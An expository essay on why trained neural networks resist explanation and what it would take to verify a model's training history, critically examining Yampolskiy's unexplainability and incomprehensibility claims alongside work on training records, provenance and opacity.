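# Why deep neural networks resist explanation, and what that means for verifying their causal history

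## What a model's causal history is and what verifying it requires

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Engineers design the network's layout, but a training procedure sets the weights. It starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights a little. The large language models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights, and a finished model is mostly a file of them. The file contains no record of what any weight is for or how it got its value.

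People therefore struggle to say why a network does what it does. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that some AI decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. People also struggle to say where a model came from, including whether its developer trained it on the documented data, whether it is a disguised copy of a competitor's model, and which training examples caused a fault. Ziesche and Yampolskiy connect the two difficulties in *The problem of AI identity*, also a chapter of their book *Considerations on the AI Endgame* (2025). They suggest that, because deep networks are unexplainable, humans may be unable to verify that one state of such a network led to another. Whether this follows depends on what a model's history consists of and what it means to verify it.

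### Weights, loss and the training step

Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the wanted output on some example. For each weight one can then ask how the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. The answer is a slope, and the list of all these slopes, one per weight, is the gradient. Moving every weight a small distance against its slope normally lowers the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, treat training as a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities together with a rule that carries their present values to their next ones. In close to their notation, a single weight $w_i$ goes from step $n$ to step $n+1$ by

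$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \, g_i(w^{(n)}, x, y)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the wanted output, $g_i$ the slope for that weight, and $\epsilon$ the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move. One such update is a training step. In practice each step uses a batch, a group of examples whose gradients the procedure averages.

The slope $g_i$ depends on all the current weights, so each step starts from whatever the steps before it left behind. A toy network makes the consequence easy to see. Give it a single weight $w$, let its output simply be $w$, and let each datum $y$ be the value the output ought to have. With a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$ the slope is $w-y$, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the update becomes

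$$w \leftarrow w + 0.5\,(y - w)$$

Each step moves the weight halfway towards the datum. If the weight starts at $w = 0$, training on 2 and then 4 moves it to 1 and then to 2.5. Training on 4 and then 2 moves it to 2, where it stays because it already equals the second datum. The data, the starting point and the rule are the same in both runs, and only the order differs. The final weight is $\frac{1}{4}y_1 + \frac{1}{2}y_2$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the first and second datum, so the second counts twice as much as the first.

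In real networks, too, a different data order generally leads to different weights, though broader features of training can stay the same. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared a random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty, using Pythia, a family of open research models. All the runs passed through the same sequence of phases. In the smaller models, the random order gave noisier gradients and stronger late spikes in one measure of instability, and these gaps narrowed as the models grew. Sorting by difficulty also changed when each source of text appeared, so the experiment does not isolate difficulty as the cause. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined which kinds of text contributed most and least at each stage, in runs that differed only in their initial weights or only in their data order.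 The broad pattern held under both changes, except in one run where learning failed altogether. Changing the order perhaps produced somewhat more variation. A researcher interested in the general course of training may therefore be able to ignore data order, but one who wants to know how a particular set of weights came about has to take it into account.

### From steps to a history

Most training procedures keep more than the weights. AdamW, a common optimizer (the part of the procedure that turns gradients into updates), also stores running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses both to scale the next update. These averages are the optimizer state. Two runs with identical weights can diverge at the next step if their optimizer states differ. The optimizer state is needed to continue or check a model's training, but not to use the model. Here, "model state"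 means the weights at one moment, plus the optimizer state if training is to continue.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, which presents a method for certifying training runs, write the whole step as one function:

$$f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i) = (\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1})$$

Here $\theta_i$, $s_i$ and $d_i$ are the current weights, optimizer state and batch of data. The function $f$ includes everything else that shapes the step: the network's layout, the loss, the learning rate and any random numbers. Applying this rule repeatedly gives a chain of states, data and update steps, and a model's causal history is the chain that produced the model state in question. Liu and Sharma count a recorded transition as invalid when the recorded next state differs from the one that $f$ gives for the recorded inputs. This definition is usefully narrow, since a transition can be valid even if the data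 were bad, the model is dangerous and nobody understands what the step did.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes the final weights as the "nearly-deterministic result" of the training settings, including the random seed, and the sequence of data. It calls this information, together with snapshots of the weights saved during training (checkpoints), a training transcript. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) labels each checkpoint with the number of training steps completed, so that a checker with two successive checkpoints and the data used between them could test that part of training on its own. The release of *OLMo* (2024), an early fully open language model, included more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools for reproducing the order of the training data. It did not include the model states between checkpoints,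 which would have to be recomputed.

Real histories are also messier than a single chain under a fixed rule. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) presents a training campaign for a language model with 23 billion weights, made up of 26 run segments. Over about 2.07 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), the team raised the batch size in stages from roughly 1 million tokens to 24 million, and scaled up the learning rate each time. Each of these changes altered the function $f$, so a history has to record when they happened. The team archived the measurements from every segment, but took the optimizer settings from the recipe committed during the campaign and did not re-audit the segments' stored configurations. The archived measurements are enough to redraw the training curve, but not to check the underlying states.

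A model's causal history also includes the stages of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models, with the data and checkpoints for every stage. Training of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model began with pretraining on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. The team then did two parallel runs on more specialised data and merged the results. Next came a stage on long documents, followed by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller and more targeted set of examples. The team then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The final stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The whole process, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including crashes and restarts.

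Two details of that account complicate the definition. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers are part of the batch, so $d_i$ depends on $\theta_i$, and a complete record must include those answers or what is needed to regenerate them exactly. The team also ran the later stages several times with different settings. The discarded runs are not part of the chain of states behind the released model, but they influenced which chain the team chose to release.

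Merging models means combining their weights, most simply by averaging them. This makes the causal chain branch and rejoin. For the smallest model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers ran the last stage of base training three times on 50 billion tokens, each time in a different random order, and averaged the results. In the toy network, averaging the two end states gives 2.25, a value that training on 2 and 4 doesn't reach in either order. The averaged model has a definite history, but that history is a graph with two branches, and its last link is an averaging operation instead of a training step.

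A model can also be part of another model's causal history without contributing any weights. In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher enters Liu and Sharma's function through $d$, whereas the ancestor of a fine-tuned model enters through $\theta$. Models now enter more often through data than through weights. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents a system that follows references through papers, code and dataset descriptions, and applies it to four well-documented releases, including Olmo 3. The system recovered 1,060 verified dependencies in its main count. A wider count of everything reachable from the four models found 1,654 dependencies, of which 350 were operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, and 28 passed on weights. Some chains of dependencies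 were eight links long. The small model SmolLM3, for instance, learned from a mathematical dataset filtered by a classifier, which had itself learned from annotations by a Llama model that SmolLM3's own documentation does not mention.

The developers had not known about some of these dependencies. A language model verified each link by comparing it with the documents cited for it, so individual entries may be wrong. The total is more likely to be too low than too high, since the system could find only dependencies that somebody had declared.

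### The causal-chain definition of AI identity

Ziesche and Yampolskiy came to causal history by asking when an AI counts as the same AI as an earlier one. They took their answer from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's work on persons. On Shoemaker's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes it, a later person is psychologically connected with you if she has her mental states in large part because of the ones you have now. These direct connections can fade over time. An old woman may have forgotten a library fine she paid as a student, but still remember her years as a lawyer, when she did remember the fine. Shoemaker therefore requires only a chain of connections between the earlier and later person, which he calls psychological continuity.

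Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition is close to Shoemaker's, with "state of an AI" in place of "mental state". It says that if the state of a present AI was caused by a state of one specific past AI, a chain of connections joins them and they are the same AI. The two need not resemble each other, so an AI that has learned a great deal or turned against its makers is still the same AI. Copies and mergers cause problems for both definitions. Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition fits training well because $\theta_{i+1}$ depends on $\theta_i$, so every ordinary training step supplies a link, and an early and a late checkpoint from the same run count as the same AI.

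To verify that the causal chain exists, Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose a test based on computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose outcome one can find only by carrying out its steps. They think the causal relation can likely be shown for symbolic AI, meaning programs built from explicit rules. For contemporary networks they find this "challenging", which they attribute to unexplainability and incomprehensibility. They conclude that pairs of AIs at different times may fall into two classes, those whose identity humans can verify and those whose identity humans cannot, but they do not place any actual pair in either class. Their argument is a few sentences long, and they end it by conceding that "verifiability by humans may not be a relevant criterion".

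Changes to a symbolic program are easier to interpret than changes to a neural network, but being able to interpret a change does not establish its history. Suppose a loan program has the rule "refuse if yearly income is below 20,000", and a programmer raises the figure to 25,000. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the changed line and tell that an applicant earning 22,000 will now fail the rule. A training step instead shifts millions or billions of a network's weights by tiny amounts, and no single shift means "be stricter about income". But even for the loan program, comparing the versions does not prove that the programmer made the edit on the date in the log, or that the newer file came from the older one rather than from a third version. Those are matters of record-keeping, and they arise for both kinds of program.

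In discussing personal identity, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what it takes for a person to persist from what counts as evidence that she has. A court may rightly conclude from matching fingerprints that the accused is the criminal, but the matching fingerprints are not what makes them the same person. Similarly, a causal chain between two model states may exist even if no one can establish it. The concession about verifiability makes sense on that reading, but it leaves open what sort of evidence would establish the chain and whether a person would have to understand the network to use that evidence.

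### Four questions about a model's past

The question "Can humans verify the history of this model?" has at least four meanings. Each requires different evidence, and a good answer to one may not help answer the others.

Suppose a developer publishes a record and claims that this computation, on these data, produced this model. The question of occurrence is whether it really did. The evidence is the record itself, with its starting state, rule, ordered batches and checkpoints, plus some way of testing that the parts fit. The obvious test is to run the recorded steps again and compare the result with the recorded one, which is called recomputation. In the toy network, a developer who reports starting at 0 and training on 4, then 2, to reach 2.5 has misreported something, since those steps give 2. But a dishonest developer can make the record consistent by also lying about the starting weight.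 From 2, the same data lead to 3 and then to 2.5, so every step checks out. The verifier therefore needs grounds for trusting the starting state as well. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) derives the random seed from the dataset, so that the declared data fix both the initial weights and the order of training. Even with an honest starting state, a developer could invent the steps that follow, since a single step from 0 on the datum 5 also ends at 2.5. Recomputation shows that a recorded computation yields the state. To show that the developer did not compose the record afterwards, a verifier also wants a commitment, a short cryptographic value published in advance that prevents anyone from changing the record unnoticed.

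Often there is no record of how a model was made, or nobody trusts the record that exists. For example, a company may suspect that a rival's model is a fine-tuned copy of its own, while the rival denies it. The question of descent is whether one model was derived from another. Without a trusted record, the evidence has to come from the models themselves, as similarities in weights or behaviour that independently trained models would almost never share. Judging that evidence requires knowing how similar unrelated models tend to be. Some kinds of descent also leave more evidence than others. A fine-tuned copy starts from its parent's weights, but according to Adhikesaven and colleagues, using one model to filter, rewrite or otherwise prepare another's data leaves little or no trace in the weights.

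Attribution means identifying which data or training steps caused a given behaviour, and even a flawless record of training is not enough to do this. The developer of the toy network knows everything about the run that ended at 2.5, but how much of that result is due to the datum 4 depends on which alternative the run is compared with. If the developer skips the step that used the 4, the weight ends at 1, so the datum made a difference of 1.5. If the developer keeps the step but replaces the 4 with a 0, the weight ends at 0.5, so the difference is 2. Both calculations are correct, so a causal claim has to specify the alternative. The most direct evidence for such a claim is a second training run with the data in question removed or replaced. This is rarely affordable for a model that took weeks to train on a thousand processors, so researchers mostly estimate the result instead.

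The remaining question is whether a person can understand how the data produced the weights and how the weights produce the behaviour. Stein and Raidl cite Anders Søgaard's 2023 definition of training-opacity, on which a network is opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, how its weights resulted from its training data. The companion notion for finished networks is inference-opacity, where experts cannot say, on inspection, why a network gives a certain output for a certain input. Evidence of understanding has to come from what people can do. One test that Stein and Raidl use is whether researchers can predict the general character of what a training set-up will produce without doing the exact calculation, and can steer it towards the behaviour they want. The toy network passes easily, since anyone can see from $\frac{1}{4}y_1 + \frac{1}{2}y_2$ what a larger second datum would do. With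 real networks, Stein and Raidl note, a researcher may have the source code, settings and training data, which together represent the learning process completely, and still find it very hard to predict what a given way of choosing the initial weights will lead to.

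## Unexplainability and incomprehensibility as impossibility claims

Ziesche and Yampolskiy's doubt about whether humans can verify an AI's past rests on two earlier claims by Yampolskiy about explaining an AI's decisions. His *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019; journal version 2020) defines unexplainability as the "impossibility of providing an explanation for certain decisions made by an intelligent system" that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". It defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human completely understanding any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

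The first definition is about what an explainer can offer and the second about what a listener can take in. Yampolskiy's abstract assigns them to different decisions: advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and people would not understand some of the explanations that the AIs could give. The definitions themselves are closer than that. Take one decision, and write $A(e)$ for "explanation $e$ is 100% accurate" and $C(e)$ for "some human can completely understand $e$". Unexplainability is then the left side of this line and incomprehensibility the right:

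$$\neg\exists e\,\big(A(e)\wedge C(e)\big)\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\forall e\,\big(A(e)\rightarrow\neg C(e)\big)$$

The two claims are logically equivalent unless "comprehensible" in the first definition requires only partial understanding or covers non-human listeners. Yampolskiy does have non-human listeners in mind, since he argues that an AI receiving the explanation would face a similar problem.

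Both definitions concern "certain decisions", so a single inexplicable decision by a single system would make the claims true. This makes them easier to defend but less informative about any given network. Yampolskiy concentrates on superintelligent systems in novel and unrestricted domains. He grants that a tic-tac-toe program is explainable and comprehensible, and that there is a spectrum between the extremes, but he offers no way to place a particular network on it. Ziesche and Yampolskiy nevertheless apply the claims to contemporary networks, so the arguments have to hold for those too.

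### From a loan decision to a copy of the network

Yampolskiy's main example is a mortgage lender whose neural network uses a hundred features of an applicant to approve or refuse a loan. A list of all hundred features and the network's weights would help the applicant little. The explanation may instead include only the one or two most important features. Yampolskiy argues that this is inaccurate because the others also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

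For example, suppose a lender scores each application by adding up the contributions of 100 features, and approves any application that scores above zero. An applicant's income adds 3 and her repayment record adds 2, but each of the other 98 features subtracts 0.06. The total is −0.88, so the lender refuses the loan even though the two largest contributions both favour approval. An explanation based on those two features alone would imply the wrong decision.

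But suppose each of the other 98 features can move the score by at most 0.05. Together they can lower it by no more than 4.9, so an applicant with those two contributions is certain to be approved. "Your income and repayment record were enough" is then a fully accurate explanation of the approval, though not of the exact score. An explanation can safely omit any factor that could not have changed the outcome being explained. Real networks combine their features in much more complicated ways than a sum, which makes such guarantees harder to obtain, but the loan example doesn't show that they are unavailable.

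Yampolskiy draws a general dilemma from the example. An AI whose decision depends on billions of factors can either simplify its explanation, which makes it less accurate, or report everything exactly, in which case the report is "just a copy" of the trained network and explains nothing. Replacing the human listener with a second AI does not help much, because a second network that received the copy would have just as much trouble explaining its decisions. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such claims, Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic go further and argue that the only perfectly correct explanation is the full execution trace, a record of every operation the system carried out. They acknowledge that the definition leaves open how to measure accuracy.

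The dilemma requires that no exact description be shorter than the model, and a model's size alone doesn't guarantee this. If a network with a million weights learned to classify every possible input correctly as even or odd, the sentence "It answers 'even' when the last digit is even" would describe its behaviour exactly, though not how the weights produce it. Yampolskiy therefore needs some reason to think that an AI's decisions can lack short, exact descriptions, and he takes one from the theory of data compression.

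### What the counting argument proves

Lossless compression shortens a file while allowing the original to be restored exactly. According to Yampolskiy, a useful explanation is similar, since it must be simpler than the complete model yet keep all the information relevant to the decision. He represents the data and model behind a decision as one long integer. Explaining the decision then amounts to compressing that integer without loss, but mathematicians have long known that some integers cannot be compressed.

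The proof is a matter of counting. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, different strings of 20 binary digits. To shorten one of them by 10 bits or more, a compressor must replace it with a string of at most 10 bits. Only 2,047 such strings exist, including the empty one. Two originals cannot share a replacement, because nobody could then tell which one to restore. At most 2,047 of the million or so originals can therefore shrink by that much, which is fewer than 1 in 512. The same limit holds for strings of any length $n$ of at least 10:

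$$\frac{2^{\,n-9}-1}{2^{\,n}}<\frac{1}{2^{9}}=\frac{1}{512}$$

Larger savings are rarer still. Fewer than 1 string in 524,288 can shrink by 20 bits or more.

The counting argument is sound for the set of all strings, but it does not identify which strings are incompressible. Text files and photographs are among the rare compressible ones because they contain regularities, such as repeated words or a patch of blue sky. Training adjusts a network's weights to capture regularities in data, so the weights are not a random string either, and a network that performs well on new examples must have captured some regularities. Yampolskiy considers whether an AI could limit itself to decisions it knows to be compressible, but rejects this because the AI would then not be making the best decision. His reason assumes that the best decisions are sometimes incompressible, which the counting argument does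 not support.

Compressibility is also a poor guide to whether people can understand something. A program can learn Go entirely by playing against itself. If the training run is exactly repeatable, the rules of Go, the training code and a random seed are enough to reproduce every weight. That is a very short description of a network with millions of weights, and it loses no information, but it would not help a spectator understand why the program made a certain move.

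A decision can also be explainable when the record containing it cannot be compressed. Suppose a lender decides 1,000 numbered applications by coin toss and records the results in a table. The table is almost certainly incompressible. Still, applicant 412 was refused because the coin came up tails, and that is a good explanation. Explaining one decision does not require summarising the whole table. Yampolskiy himself required only that an explanation keep the information relevant to the decision, but his reduction to compression applies to the entire combination of data and model.

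Yampolskiy cites an earlier idea that separates length from difficulty, K-incomprehensibility, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998 to measure how hard it is to find a good explanation of a string. As Yampolskiy quotes them, being hard to comprehend is different from being hard to compress or slow to compute. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, measures the amount of information in the string "but not the complexity to understand" it. No general procedure can calculate a string's value of $k$, although a program can check whether a string is comprehensible at a given level. K-incomprehensibility is closer to what Yampolskiy needs than the counting argument is. But Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists it as "just definitions", and someone would have to apply it to a network's decisions before it could show that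 any of them are incomprehensible.

### Explanations as proofs

Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility starts from the view that an ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program could explain sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Proofs can be arbitrarily long and complex, and any limit on people's ability to follow them would also limit their ability to follow explanations. Any network can in principle be converted into an enormous tree of "if" statements, but he thinks this would make it readable without making it understandable.

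Philosophers of mathematics have argued about very long proofs since the 1970s. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, recounts that Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, failed this test because a computer had to check more than 1,000 configurations. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken did survey all the configurations, using a computer. If Teller is right, the length of a proof limits what people can check unaided, a much weaker limit than Yampolskiy needs.

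A more basic difficulty with treating explanations as proofs of correctness is that wrong decisions can have explanations too. When a chess program blunders away its queen, nobody can prove the move correct, but it may still have a simple explanation, for example that the program looked only four moves ahead and the trap was five moves deep. Explanations of wrong decisions are the ones that matter to anyone investigating a failure.

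The same confusion affects Yampolskiy's use of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures and explanations onto proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He adds that the mapping need not preserve the meaning of the decisions. But the claim that a particular network gives a particular output for a particular input describes a finite calculation, and carrying out the calculation proves it, so it is not one of the statements that Gödel's theorem shows to be unprovable.

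Yampolskiy also relies on a theorem about software and the agents who reason about it. Charlesworth first published the theorem in 2006 and explains it in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). It concerns halting problems, which are questions about whether a given program eventually stops. These can be hard to answer even for short programs. For example, a short program can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one. Proving that this program never stops amounts to proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than 350 years.

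Suppose that some software $S$ tries to answer halting problems, and that an agent $A$ can correctly prove certain facts about $S$, including whether it answers any given problem wrongly. Charlesworth shows that $A$ can then prove that $S$ lacks one of $A$'s own abilities. From $S$ one can mechanically build another program, $S'$, that makes any answer $S$ gives about it wrong:

- If $S$ answers that $S'$ halts, then $S'$ runs forever.
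- If $S$ answers that $S'$ runs forever, then $S'$ halts.
- If $S$ never answers, $S'$ runs forever.

If $A$ proves that $S$ gives no wrong answer about $S'$, then $S$ must have given no answer, so $S'$ runs forever. If $A$ proves that $S$ does answer wrongly, then $A$ works out $S$'s answer and takes the opposite. In both cases $A$ settles a halting problem that $S$ cannot. Unlike earlier attempts to draw such conclusions from Gödel and Turing, the proof does not assume that either $A$ or $S$ is infallible in general.

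It follows that no agent can prove all these facts about software that matches the agent's own ability to solve halting problems. This is a real limit on comprehending a powerful AI, but it rules out a very demanding kind of comprehension, in which the agent can judge $S$'s performance on every possible program. Charlesworth used the word "understand" in the original theorem, but for clarity the later version refers only to what an agent can "correctly deduce". To conclude that no agent can fully comprehend itself, he needs an additional thesis, which he takes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Yampolskiy then adds his own claim that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. None of this applies directly to a loan decision, because a single pass through an ordinary network ends after a known number of operations, so there is no halting problem to solve.

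### The gap between explainer and listener

The remaining argument is that people may not be clever enough. Yampolskiy points out that universities test applicants because some subjects require a certain level of ability, and that adults give young children simplified or false answers about where babies come from. He expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be at least as large as the gap between an adult and a child. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, whereas a machine might hold a trillion. He also predicts that people won't be able to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high.

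Some of this evidence is weak. The average quantitative score on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study, is 163 for prospective mathematics students and 148 for prospective history students. These averages describe who applies to each subject, not the minimum score needed to understand it. IQ scores rank people against one another, and there is no established way to assign an IQ to a concept. The limit of seven items is real, but people get around it by writing things down and grouping many details under one idea. In an earlier paper, Yampolskiy argued that humans can never fully understand some minds because those minds have far more possible states than a human mind. But people can understand something with more states than they could ever go through, such as a thirty-digit odometer, if they know how it works.

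Yampolskiy's comparison with simple computing machines is better, though it supports a more modest conclusion. A finite automaton, a machine with a small fixed memory, cannot check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, while a machine with expandable memory can. He suggests that humans stand in a similar relation to a superintelligence. Yet he concedes that in theory, given infinite time, humans and superintelligent machines belong to the same class. Incomprehensibility is therefore a practical limit on time and memory, and it will vary with the decision in question and the tools available. The limit may still be severe, since a person who would need 10,000 years to study an explanation cannot follow it in practice.

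Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists Charlesworth's theorem as proven, but unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proven.

### How accurate an explanation has to be

Yampolskiy writes at the end of his paper that a "non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable". This claim is far stronger than his definitions, which concern only certain decisions and explanations that are 100% accurate. The second version of the lender is a counterexample to it, unless one dismisses that case as trivial. A more plausible claim is that more accurate explanations are often less simple, in which case one needs to know how much accuracy a given purpose requires. An applicant who wants to know what to change before she reapplies needs less accuracy than an engineer trying to find out why the network treats two similar applicants differently.

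Lucas Perry raised this objection in the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), a podcast interview. Perry said that adults' explanations to children always lose something, but that the child can still be safe in the adult's care. Yampolskiy accepted that an explanation which skips one unimportant variable may be good enough. He replied that the unexplained share of the decision grows with the gap in intelligence, and that a child who relies on an adult is not in control. This is a good reply if the aim is to keep control of a superintelligence. It also replaces a claim of impossibility with a claim about how much of the decision is left unexplained, which somebody would need to measure.

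Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives the trade-off a mathematical form. An AI system is a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation is another function $g$ that imitates it. The complexity of each, $K(f)$ or $K(g)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao then asks how small the error can be if the explanation may use at most $k$ bits:

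$$\varepsilon_f(k)=\min_{K(g)\le k}\ \text{error}(f,g)$$

If the error is the worst mismatch over all inputs, it falls to zero only when $k$ reaches $K(f)$. This is because an explanation without errors computes the same function as the model, so they have the same shortest program. This confirms part of Yampolskiy's dilemma, since an exact imitation cannot be simpler than the model. But simplicity here is measured by the shortest possible program, which may be far shorter than the list of weights. For example, $K(f)$ is tiny for the network that recognises even numbers.

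Rao also examines how quickly the required length grows with the accuracy demanded. For functions whose output changes only gradually with the input, one method is to divide the range of inputs into small boxes and store one value for each. With ten divisions per feature, two features require 100 boxes, and the mortgage lender's hundred features require $10^{100}$. Other methods can need far less storage. The simplified lender's score also depends on a hundred features, but a hundred numbers describe it exactly. Rao argues that the exponential growth is intrinsic to the problem and gives a lower limit on the error, but that limit cannot hold for every gradually changing function. A function that always outputs zero never changes, and a one-line program reproduces it perfectly.

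Another of Rao's theorems concerns functions that assign a yes or no at random to every string of $n$ bits. It states that for almost any such function, every explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of $2^n$ answers gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. This is too strong, because a program that stores nine tenths of the table and guesses the rest will be wrong on about 5% of inputs. Rao's method of proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, which is still a striking result. Its relevance to trained networks is doubtful, for the same reason given in the discussion of compression. In a random table, the answers for some inputs give no clue to the others, so a network that predicts unseen cases well cannot be approximating one.

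Explaining one decision should be easier than explaining a whole model, and Rao shows that, for a given length, the best explanation of the model's behaviour near a single input never has a larger worst-case error than the best explanation for all inputs. He also claims that these local explanations can be very short, but his proof is convincing only for a neighbourhood so small that the model's output hardly changes within it. The explanation is then a constant equal to that output. Telling a refused applicant that very similar people would also be refused is accurate and easy to understand, but she would learn little from it. Rao measures how well one function imitates another, but an explanation of a decision usually has to identify what made the difference.

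Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once. This does not rule out having all three for a system of limited complexity. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge addresses a similar gap between theory and practice in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It was replying to Alfonseca and colleagues, who had argued that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never takes an unsafe action. According to CSER, their argument does not preclude practical work on the foundations of safety.

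Yampolskiy discusses a version of this objection in the Future of Life Institute interview. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for determining a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs do, and critics respond that engineers design their programs rather than receive arbitrary ones. Yampolskiy accepts this point, but he estimates that perhaps 10% of the projects trying to build human-level AI have a safety team, and says the rest are in effect handing over arbitrary code. His reply has some force for deep learning, because engineers don't choose the individual weights. But training selects those weights for a purpose, and a result about all possible programs does not settle what researchers can learn about the ones training produces.

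### Humphreys's epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science had a related concept before deep learning became dominant. Paul Humphreys introduced epistemic opacity in 2004 to describe computer simulations in which "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Beisbart). Under his more general 2009 definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

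This differs from Yampolskiy's claims in three ways. Opacity is a property of a process, whereas unexplainability concerns the decisions it produces. Opacity also depends on who is looking and when, so better tools or more study might remove it. Finally, Humphreys requires only the relevant elements, whereas Yampolskiy requires complete accuracy. A 2026 essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber adds time pressure, using "Humphreys opacity" to mean the inability to survey the steps from input to output quickly enough to help the person responsible for a decision.

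Beisbart objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements are relevant. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate on a given date, a scientist can know them all by looking at the output, and the simulation isn't opaque. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Training a network raises the same problem. A developer can list the stages of training and test the model after each one, but could never work through the multiplications inside a single training step. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its results arise. This makes opacity a matter of degree, like Yampolskiy's spectrum, and separates the difficulty of checking the steps from the difficulty of understanding the result.

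People can have good grounds to trust a result even when the method that produced it is opaque in this sense. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) discusses the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that collects data faster than astronomers can analyse it. Its 2019 image, the first of a black hole's shadow, used observations from 2017. Machine learning could speed up the work, although people cannot follow a deep network's computations in a reasonable time, either in training or in use. Doboszewski and Elder argue that, if other methods provide independent checks on the results, astronomers can establish such a method's reliability without explaining how it works, just as scientists learned to trust microscopes.

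They are more worried about simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The number of computational steps is part of the trouble, but scientists also don't fully understand the models themselves. A machine-learning method that depends on these simulations has the same problem, and making the network easier to interpret would not solve it.

Their argument is about whether an output is reliable, not where a model came from, but it suggests a gap in Ziesche and Yampolskiy's doubt. Yampolskiy's definitions are about explaining decisions, and neither mentions how a system reached its present state. He dismisses an exact report of a network's workings because it would explain nothing to a human reader. But a verifier checking whether a computation occurred wants exactly that report, since they can recompute the steps without understanding them.

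## Why a trained network resists explanation

Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number in it and, given enough time, repeat every multiplication. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this sets networks apart from what physicists study. A physicist's equations may fail to match the material they describe, whereas mathematics and code specify a neural network completely. Researchers who can't explain a network therefore already have all the facts about how it computes.

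Many writers have attributed the difficulty of explaining trained networks to different properties of the networks. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, tested each proposed cause separately.

### A test for sources of opacity

A doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by saying that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer. Søgaard's two kinds of opacity correspond to these two justifications. Inference-opacity concerns how a network gets from an input to an output, and training-opacity concerns how it gets its weights from the training data.

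He considers five properties that almost all deep networks share:

- size: a network has an overwhelming number of weights;
- continuity: it calculates with numbers that can take any value, not with discrete symbols;
- nonlinearity: its output is not simply a weighted sum of its inputs;
- instrumentality: nobody gave its internal values a meaning;
- incrementality: its weights come from many small updates, each on a different batch of data.

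To test whether a property makes networks opaque, Søgaard starts with a model that people already understand, adds that one property, and asks whether they still understand it. Removing a property from a network would be a poor test, because several properties might each be enough to make it opaque, and it would then stay opaque after losing one of them. One of his starting models is a small decision tree, a set of nested if-else rules. The other is a small naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each feature occurs in each class and combines the resulting probabilities. A person can work out either model by hand from the training data, and the order of the data does not affect the result.

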